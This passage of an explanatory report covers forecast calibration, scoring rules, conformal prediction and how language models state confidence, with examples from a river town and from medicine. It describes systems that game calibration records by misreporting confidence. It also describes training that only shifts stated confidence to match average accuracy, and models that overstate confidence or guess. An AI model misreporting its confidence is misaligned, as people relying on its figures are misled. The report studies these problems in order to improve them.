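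Forecasters who see results as they go can also improve their calibration record by misreporting their confidence. Suppose a system has given 50% on ten days and the river passed the mark on seven of them. Four days follow when the river is certain to stay low. If the system gives 50% on those days too, its record at 50% becomes 7 out of 14, which matches the forecast exactly. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when forecasts and outcomes alternate, no measure that reliably tells calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can entirely remove the incentive to misreport, although it can be made extremely small. Hartline and colleagues found a measure without this incentive for forecasts that are all made before any outcome is known. A town that pays its supplier by results should still be wary of writing a target ECE into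 the contract.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average the squares:

> Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. In the bottom row of the town's table, the system gave a 90% chance and the river passed the mark 7 times in 10. Each of the seven hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. If the system had given 70%, each hit would have added 0.09 and each miss 0.49, for a score of 0.21.

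No other figure would have done better than 70%. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, p(1 − p), which is 0.21 here. The second term is the penalty for stating a probability other than p, and it is zero only when q equals p. A score with this property is called strictly proper, and a forecaster who wants to minimise it should report exactly what she believes.

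Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the town had averaged the unsquared distances instead, stating 70% would score 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% would score 0.30, which is better. A supplier would then get its best score by raising every forecast above 50% to 100%.

The Brier score of the full table is 0.154, which is hard to interpret on its own. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, splits it into three parts:

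| Part | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | How unpredictable the river is from its base rate alone: 0.28 × 0.72 | 0.2016 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | How far the observed frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate | 0.0576 |
| Calibration error (added) | The average squared gap between stated and observed | 0.0100 |

The program that always prints "28%" has no resolution and no calibration error, so it scores 0.2016. The town's system does better because it gains more from resolution than it loses through miscalibration. Relabelling its two upper groups "40%" and "70%" would remove the remaining 0.01 of calibration error.

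Resolution differs slightly from discrimination because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme example of a classifier that is always wrong. Its forecasts separate the two outcomes perfectly, so it has the highest possible resolution, and its errors show up only in the calibration term. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that Murphy's split is exact only when forecasts take a limited set of values. With continuous forecasts, the analyst must again choose bins.

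### The system's accuracy and the case at hand

Scores like these describe a system over many cases, but the person reading a recommendation needs the probability that this particular output is right. The two can differ greatly.

Imagine a screening program for a disease that affects 1% of patients. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90% of the people who have the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, so it correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't. Among 10,000 patients:

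| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The program is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 patients, so its supplier can truthfully call it 90% accurate, although a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged patients have the disease, so a flag is right about 8% of the time. A flag still raises the probability that a patient has the disease from 1% to 8%, which might justify a cheap blood test but is unlikely to justify an operation.

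Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags. The doctor needs the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which also depends on how common the disease is among her own patients. In a specialist clinic where 20% have it, the same program would flag 180 of every 200 sick patients and 80 of every 800 healthy ones, so 69% of its flags would be right. If a disclosure record contains only "accuracy: 90%", neither doctor can work out how likely a flag is to be right.

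Even the 8% is an average over everyone flagged, from patients who barely crossed the program's threshold to those far above it. A calibrated probability for each patient is better, but it can also be an average. Patients given 30% may be a mixture of younger people with a 20% risk and older people with a 40% risk. Van Calster and colleagues' strictest standard requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of characteristics, and they regard it as utopian.

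### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It turns a model's output into a set or range of answers that will contain the truth at a chosen rate, say 90%, even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, which on the river would work like this:

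1. **Hold out some cases.** The town sets aside 99 past forecasts that the developers did not use to build the model, along with the river levels that followed.
2. **Score each case.** The score measures how badly the model did. Here it is the distance between the forecast level and the actual one.
3. **Find the quantile.** With n cases and a 90% target, sort the scores and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.56 m.
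4. **Form the prediction set.** For a new forecast of 4.18 m, include every level within 0.56 m, which gives a range of 3.62 m to 4.74 m.

For a choice between labels, such as diagnoses, the score can be one minus the probability the model gave the correct label. If the quantile is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. The set might contain one diagnosis for an easy case and five for a hard one.

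The method requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. Today's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 earlier errors, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of landing in the first 90. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve and the model doesn't have to be good, though a bad model gets wide ranges. If someone dredges the river after the 99 forecasts, however, the new errors may no longer resemble the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

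The promised 90% is an average over all cases and over the random choice of the 99 used in the calculation. Suppose the range contains the true level on 95% of ordinary days and 45% of stormy ones. If one day in ten is stormy, coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, but the range misses the true level on 55% of stormy days, when the officer most needs it.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts of Alzheimer's disease met their stated coverage overall but often fell short for the patients at highest risk. They audited two forecasting models on two groups of patients, choosing the high-risk subgroups before looking at the results. Standard conformal methods fell short for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. In one of the patient groups, ranges built for 90% coverage contained the true values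 for only 83% of visits by the most severely impaired patients.

Running the procedure separately for each subgroup can fix this only if the subgroups have enough cases. With nine held-out patients, even a range as wide as the largest error among them will cover a tenth patient only 90% of the time, so meeting a 95% target would require an infinitely wide range. When Zhong and colleagues calibrated separately for people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, the ranges had 58% coverage instead of the intended 95%. A more sophisticated way of pooling data restored coverage for nearly every subgroup, but for severely impaired patients, the ranges that reached 90% coverage were about twice as wide as the ordinary ones.

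*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) sets out the proof that, for continuous quantities, a method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions only if its ranges are infinitely long on average. A disclosure record that gives "3.62 m to 4.74 m (90%)" should therefore say which cases the 90% averages over. It should also keep the probability that the river will pass the danger mark, because the mark lies within the range and the range alone doesn't show that probability.

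### What a check costs

How many cases does it take to confirm that "90%" means 90%? To estimate a rate p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, the standard approximation is

> n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

For a rate of 90% and a margin of three points, the number of forecasts needed (n) is 1.96² × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or about 384, all of which must be forecasts of about 90%. A 70% rate requires nearly 900 forecasts for the same margin. Narrowing the margin from three points to one multiplies the number needed by nine.

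Much smaller samples can still reveal gross errors. A system whose stated 90% confidence is accurate will be right in seven or fewer of ten cases about 7% of the time, so a record of 7 in 10 is grounds only for suspicion. The same system will be right in 14 or fewer of 20 cases about 1% of the time, so a record of 14 in 20 is much harder to attribute to bad luck.

The cases must also be independent. Twelve hourly forecasts of one storm will mostly be right or wrong together, so they count for little more than one. If the river town sees 12 separate storms a year that merit a 90% forecast, it will need 32 years to collect 384. Pooling records from similar towns is quicker, but it tests the system across the whole group and could miss a fault in this town. Models can lose calibration when they are used in a new place. ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model from the earlier example, still separated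 malignant from benign tumours well in 894 later patients (an AUROC of 0.91), but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

An honest entry in the river record would give the likelihood and the evidence for it: "70%. On 112 earlier occasions when the system gave 65–75%, the river passed the mark 81 times." That is 72%, give or take about eight points. It falls well short of proof, but the officer can see how often the river passed the mark after similar forecasts.

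### Rare, late and altered outcomes

For rare events, even a long record may contain few or no occurrences. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues repeated a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for drawing a precise calibration curve. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 200 patients with the event takes a sample of about 20,000. If an event has never happened in n independent cases, the data rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. A thousand cases without a dam failure are therefore compatible with any risk up to about 0.3%, so they can't show whether a system should put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Developers can check how well the system predicts more common events, such as high water behind the dam, but they should describe any inference from those results to dam failures as an assumption.

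The Brier score can also mislead here. Where the prevalence is 1%, giving everyone a 1% risk scores 0.0099, which looks far better than the town's 0.154 but reflects no skill. Dividing a system's score by that of the base-rate forecast, and subtracting the result from one, gives the base-rate forecast a score of zero.

Calibration is also hard to check when outcomes come late. A ten-year risk of heart disease takes ten years to check, and by then doctors may treat the disease differently. Van Calster and colleagues mention fertility clinics, where a move towards transferring fewer embryos may have changed the calibration of models that predict treatment success. Developers can test today's model on old records immediately, but the result applies to the patients and treatments of that time. They can fairly claim only that the model was calibrated for a stated group over a stated period.

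Outcomes are hardest to use when the advice itself has changed them. Suppose a hospital system estimates a 40% risk of deterioration for each of 100 patients, the staff treat all of them, and 20 deteriorate. The estimate may have been right and treatment prevented half of the 40 expected cases, or the true risk may have been 20% and treatment did nothing. The hospital can't tell from these outcomes whether the warnings were effective or exaggerated. If its engineers then retrain the system on those results, it may rate such patients as fairly safe and stop flagging them.

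One solution is to run the system silently before launch, recording its forecasts without showing them to staff. Another is to withhold some alerts at random, which is defensible only where nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. Both methods measure patients' risk under the care they would have received without the alerts, but the results of a silent trial become outdated as that care changes.

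The town can score its river forecasts normally when it responds by closing the road, because that doesn't affect the water. Asking the dam operator to hold water back does affect it, and the forecast assumed the release wouldn't change. If the town scores only the days when that assumption held, severe forecasts will be underrepresented, because those are when the operator is most likely to hold water back.

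## Why language models state the wrong confidence and what improves it

The flood system's 70% comes from a calculation that its engineers designed to produce a probability. A language model produces text, so when one drafts the recommendation, its developers have to choose how to get a probability from it, and the available methods measure quite different things.

### Four ways to get a number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If an officer asks "Will the river pass the mark? Answer yes or no", software can read off the probability of "yes". This measures how likely the model is to write "yes", which is only a proxy for how likely the river is to pass the mark. In longer answers, phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "the road will flood" and "expect water on the road",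 split the probability between them. Token probabilities are also much less informative when the model writes out its reasoning first. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the model will almost certainly give C as its final answer, however poor the reasoning was.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer and explained that 25 meant a random guess among four options. Asking works with any model, even one whose owner reveals only its text. But the number is generated text too, and it follows human habits such as favoring round numbers. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the percentages stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

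Developers can also ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers agree. The last method is a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether the model will be right. Researchers fit the formula to activations from questions with known answers.

| Method | What it measures | What it requires |
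|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model is to write this answer | Probabilities that some companies withhold |
| Asking | The number the model writes when prompted | Only the text |
| Repeated samples | How consistent the answers are | Only the text, but many times the computing |
| Probe | Patterns in the activations that accompany right answers | The model's internals and a set of marked answers |

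None of these methods is reliably the best. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554 (0.5 is guessing). A measure based on the first token's probabilities reached 0.701, and a probe reached 0.805. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a different small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In that test, token probabilities did better than a probe, scoring 0.72 against 0.55.

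Cacioli also reports an almost perfect 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but that figure is calculated from how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key. A system in use can count only how many answers agree. On 729 of 2,000 similar questions, all ten of Gemma's answers were wrong. If all ten wrong answers to a question matched, counting agreement would have given that answer the highest possible confidence.

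### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that the answers couldn't end up in training data. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the whole set three times. One human volunteer also answered it, with internet access and a minute per question.

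Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103. The human scored 0.105, which is too close to call. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. The ranking looks different after allowing for accuracy, because a model that is usually right has an easier job. A model that always stated its own overall accuracy would be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all, so its score makes a fair comparison:

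| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% better |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% better |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% better |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 48% worse |

The two leading models had similar expected calibration errors (0.069 and 0.086), so Claude's larger gain probably reflects better discrimination between right and wrong answers. Gemini got the same score mainly by being right more often. Flash-Lite had a calibration error of 0.344, and most of its confidence percentages fell either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

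The benchmark's baseline is 0.1875, the score from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Five of the 15 models had higher (worse) scores, but that does not by itself show poor calibration. A model that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.21. Random guessing scores better because a guess that is wrong 75% of the time is easier to predict than an answer that is right 70% of the time.

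### Forecasts of success on open conjectures

A harder test is to have a model predict its own success on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026, and several copies of it then worked on the list until 1 September.

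An audit removed eight problems that had been solved before the forecasts and five that were badly stated. The model solved nine of the remaining 87. The researchers checked the solutions with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, although some proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
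| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model was very poorly calibrated, with an average forecast of 61.7% and a success rate of 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every problem. Its discrimination was much better, with an AUROC of 0.714, because it tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it went on to solve.

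With only nine successes, though, the standard error of that AUROC is about 0.1, so the true value could be anywhere from slightly above chance to excellent. The successes were also not all independent, since one argument settled two problems and another settled three. The model picked the problems itself, which makes its calibration look worse than it would on a random list. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of everything it rates at 50% or more will include many problems it rated too high. This effect is unlikely to account for a gap of 50 points.

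### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found them overconfident by nine points on average. But most of the models were underconfident on school-level science and reading questions, which were easy for them, and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they were right only 59% of the time.

LifeEval varies the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. The model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year range, the models stated an average of 34.2% when the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated an average of 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by much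 less than the real chance did. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before answering, did much better than chat models on LifeEval. Their guesses were hardly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%), but their calibration error was 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their stated confidence also followed the true probability more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48, so they discriminated better. The life tables may have been in the models' training data, which would have helped. The study also discarded 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because it could not score them, though they may have been some of the most appropriate replies.

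### Training that rewards guessing

On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student with a 10% chance of being right should guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers put language models in this position permanently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model to do well on them will get a model that guesses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

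They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. Answering with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average, while answering with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

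This account explains convincingly why models guess instead of abstaining, but it explains wrong percentages less directly. Right-or-wrong marking does not score the percentage. A correct answer earns one point whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence, so nothing in the training makes the stated confidence more accurate.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded only correctness. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. On other subjects, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

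Training on people's ratings of answers may add to the problem. Michael and colleagues suggest that this training will make models state more confidence if people prefer answers that sound sure.

GPT-4, from 2023, is an older example of how later training can make a model's confidence less accurate. A model's initial training, on predicting text, rewards accurate probabilities, as a proper scoring rule does. Charts that OpenAI published in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) described this as a trade-off in which developers reduced false statements but made calibration worse. The loss varied between tests. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4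 gave a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of one small model. The original version and one trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third, also trained on comparisons of better and worse answers, was not. Training on such comparisons doesn't use a proper scoring rule. These results concern probabilities inside old or small models, so they are a poor guide to the percentages a 2026 model gives when asked.

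### An accuracy signal that doesn't reach the answer

A model's activations may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence percentage it writes. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right, then fitted a probe to predict that rate from its activations. In one of the models, the probe's output correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. A separate probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

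Each probe defines a direction in activation space along which its prediction rises. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. The accuracy and confidence directions had a similarity below 0.04 at every layer of the model, so moving the activations along one direction barely changes the other probe's prediction.

Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the finding means that the two signals are about as unrelated as chance would make them. Miao and Ungar checked this by comparing sets of ten directions for each signal, and the angles between them were close to those for random sets. That fits their conclusion that the model has usable information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when writing a percentage. However, the probe was trained on marked answers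 and the model was not, so the model may not have been able to use the pattern that the probe found.

They also report that asking for a solution and a confidence rating together makes things worse. When they compared activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate itself, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be misleading, because their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution. The model hadn't written any reasoning when it gave its rating, so the reversal must have another cause. The finding is also compatible with the good results of reasoning models on LifeEval, which came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

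### Rescaling

The easiest fix is to adjust the model's probabilities without changing the model itself. In temperature scaling, a developer divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A 90% probability is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. The developer chooses the temperature that best fits a set of held-out cases.

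Temperature scaling keeps yes-or-no forecasts in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. It also depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested it on two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on data like their training data. On unfamiliar data, it helped more to train the models not to put all their probability on one answer.

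The hard-easy effect suggests that today's models have the same difficulty. Most of Michael and colleagues' models were underconfident on the science questions, so a correction fitted to those questions would raise the percentages. The same correction would also raise the percentages on the law school puzzles, where they were already too high.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the trouble is that training ignores the percentage, the obvious remedy is to reward it. Damani and colleagues had their model give a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

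> reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

A model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right, because an answer with probability p of being right and an accurate percentage scores p² on average. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% incurs no penalty, but it scores zero. This result depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, another common one, an answer with an accurately stated 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, which is worse than the deliberately wrong answer.

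The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions, after removing the paragraphs that held the answer from some of them. Calibration error fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the ordinary reward, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, including mathematics, trivia and science, the error was 0.21, which is less than half the error under the ordinary reward but seven times the error on the questions it trained on.

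In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a reason why such rewards don't work better. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model generates, and the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. A model that almost never writes "20%" is rarely rewarded for it, even when 20% would have earned more. When the researchers trained a model with the Brier penalty, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few high values until the average matched its accuracy, without learning which answers should get lower confidence.

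To correct the model's stated confidence, CalibSFT adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 60%, so the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at every target value. It learns only the confidence from wrong answers, so that it doesn't pick up their faulty reasoning.

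The table shows the two studies' results on the subject used in training and on new subjects. The studies used different models and questions, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Study and training | Calibration error, same subject | Calibration error, new subjects | AUROC, same subject | AUROC, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
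| Damani and colleagues: with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues: correctness only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues: with Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues: CalibSFT, then Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The extra stage also improved both measures for four other reward schemes, on both old and new subjects. Without the reinforcement learning that follows, it reduced calibration error on new subjects from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The lower AUROC means the model had become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration error alone would not have shown.

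Even the best of these results on new subjects leaves an average gap of 18 points between stated confidence and accuracy. With that much error, a duty officer couldn't safely weigh the stated percentage against the cost of closing a road.

### A negative result on Gemma

An experiment by Cacioli also failed because it had too few low-confidence examples. He had registered his method and success criteria before collecting results. He had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question from the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to state those targets, but used only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it falsehoods. This removed most of the questions with low targets.

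Afterwards the AUROC of the model's stated confidence had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy on new trivia questions from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules he had registered, these results meant he should stop. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model's best strategy was to state 95% every time.

Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, in what he labels an exploratory analysis. AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. With unshuffled targets, the model stated either 5% or 95% for almost every question. It was right on 22.3% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77.1% of those where it stated 95%. Replacing the two values with 22% and 77% would make them calibrated for this kind of trivia. Accuracy still dropped, to 49.7%.

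On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that was not used in the training, AUROC was only 0.616, up from 0.535. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. A gain that large more likely came from a change in how the model presented its answers than from new knowledge. The control can't show which explanation is right, because its answers were so wordy that the scoring program could read only 66 of the 498.

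### Steering

Miao and Ungar correct a model's stated confidence while the model is writing it. They gave a model the same questions with 11 different instructions, some of which produced high confidence and some low. They then subtracted the average activations in the low-confidence cases from those in the high-confidence cases to get a steering vector, a direction that represents "more confident". Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations raises or lowers the confidence it states. On mathematics problems, one model's average stated confidence ranged from 23% with strong downward steering to 99% with strong upward steering.

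In the full method, a probe first estimates from the model's activations how likely the model is to solve the problem. The software then applies the push that should make the stated confidence match that estimate. Calibration error on mathematics problems fell from 35.1 points to 3.3 in one model, from 14.9 to 3.7 in another, and from 36.0 to 10.7 in the third.

It is less clear that the method works on new subjects. A steering vector from mathematics also moved the percentages on trivia and general knowledge, though by only about ten points over the whole range in one of the three models. This shows the vector can change the number, but not that the new number is right. Getting the right number depends on the probe, and the calibration results for the full method cover only mathematics. The probe's estimate is already a usable confidence figure, so a developer with access to the activations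 could print it beside the answer and skip the steering. Steering mainly helps when the model itself has to state the number.

### Showing a percentage that nobody has checked

Suppose the river town buys an assistant built on a language model. The assistant advises closing the road and adds "85% confident", but nobody has compared its percentages with what happened on the town's roads.

The argument for showing the number is that a rough signal is better than none. Without it, the officer still has to judge the advice, but only by its wording. Even badly calibrated numbers can be useful, as they were with the conjectures. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones.

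The argument against showing the number is that people will use it as a probability, because that is what a percentage means. Under a rule of going ahead when the stated chance is at least 50%, people would have gone ahead with all 87 conjectures, and 78 would have failed. The errors also tend to be largest on hard questions, where people most want help. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which presents another method of correcting confidence after training, warns that even improved calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong. But that warning applies to any forecast short of certainty, and it is a better reason to explain the number than to hide it.

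Which argument is stronger depends on what the reader will do with the number. Choosing which of 50 roads to inspect first requires only discrimination, so the assistant could sort the list and leave out the percentages, once someone has checked that the order is informative. Deciding whether to close a road requires weighing a probability against the consequences, and an unchecked percentage is then worse than saying that no reliable figure exists. At least one accounting protocol bars such percentages.

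The software can log every percentage from the first day without displaying it. The town can then compare the percentages with outcomes and start displaying them when the record is good enough. Labelling the figure "not yet checked on this task" would be accurate, but it is a weaker safeguard than hiding it because the officer would have to guess how much to subtract. For the conjectures, the right amount was about 50 points.

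## Stating assumptions and missing information

Even when similar forecasts have been accurate in the past, a percentage holds only under certain conditions. The river forecast of 70% depends on the dam releasing water at the same rate all day.

The assumption about the dam's release concerns a fact about the world. Other assumptions concern the data, such as that the gauge still measures from the same zero point as before its last repair, or what the user wants. Advice to close the road makes sense if the town mainly wants to keep cars out of the water, but if the road is also the only ambulance route to two villages, the officer might prefer to keep one lane open under guard. She can check the release by phoning the dam and the gauge by sending a crew, but she has to decide the aim herself. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal a mistaken assumption about that aim, because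 even a perfectly calibrated forecast can serve the wrong purpose.

A system can report missing information only if it can detect the gap. The flood software is set to receive a reading from the upstream gauge every few minutes, so it can report that none has come since 03:00. But it has no field for culverts, so it can't report that builders blocked one under the road last week. If the software finds no gaps, the entry under "missing information" should therefore read "none detected" rather than "none".

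*HiddenLens* (2026) presents a tool for finding hidden assumptions in software requirements. It defines these as everything a competent software architect would need to assume or satisfy to build the requirement correctly, except what the requirement already states. The full list is hard to draw up because experts in different fields, such as a dam engineer and a road engineer, would write different ones. A town can find some of the gaps it hasn't noticed by having both engineers read the record, and others by adding an entry whenever a forecast fails for a reason that wasn't listed.

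### How predictive models fill in missing inputs

Many predictive models are formulas that need a value for every input, so developers add a step that fills any blanks before the formula runs. This step may insert the average from past records, repeat the last reading, or estimate the value from the other inputs. Some decision-tree models instead send a case with a blank down a default branch. Unless the developers add a warning, the output looks the same as one based on complete data.

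In the silent gauge example, the 70% was an average of two forecasts, 90% if the upstream river was rising fast and 40% if it was steady. The river is steady on most days of the year, so a program that inserted the typical reading would print 40% instead of 70%. A better program would run the formula for each plausible reading, weight each result by the probability of that reading, and show the range of 40% to 90% beside the average.

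Missing values can also be informative. A hospital may have no blood test on file because the doctor thought the patient looked well, and a river gauge may have stopped reporting because a flood carried it away. Filling these gaps with averages would probably overstate the danger to the patient and understate the danger from the flood. The record should list each input the software filled in and the value it used, so that someone who knows why the reading is missing can correct that value.

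### How language models fill gaps in a request

A language model has no fixed list of inputs, so missing information doesn't show up as an empty field. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescribed dose of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that answers "100 mg" has assumed that the dog weighs 20 kg.

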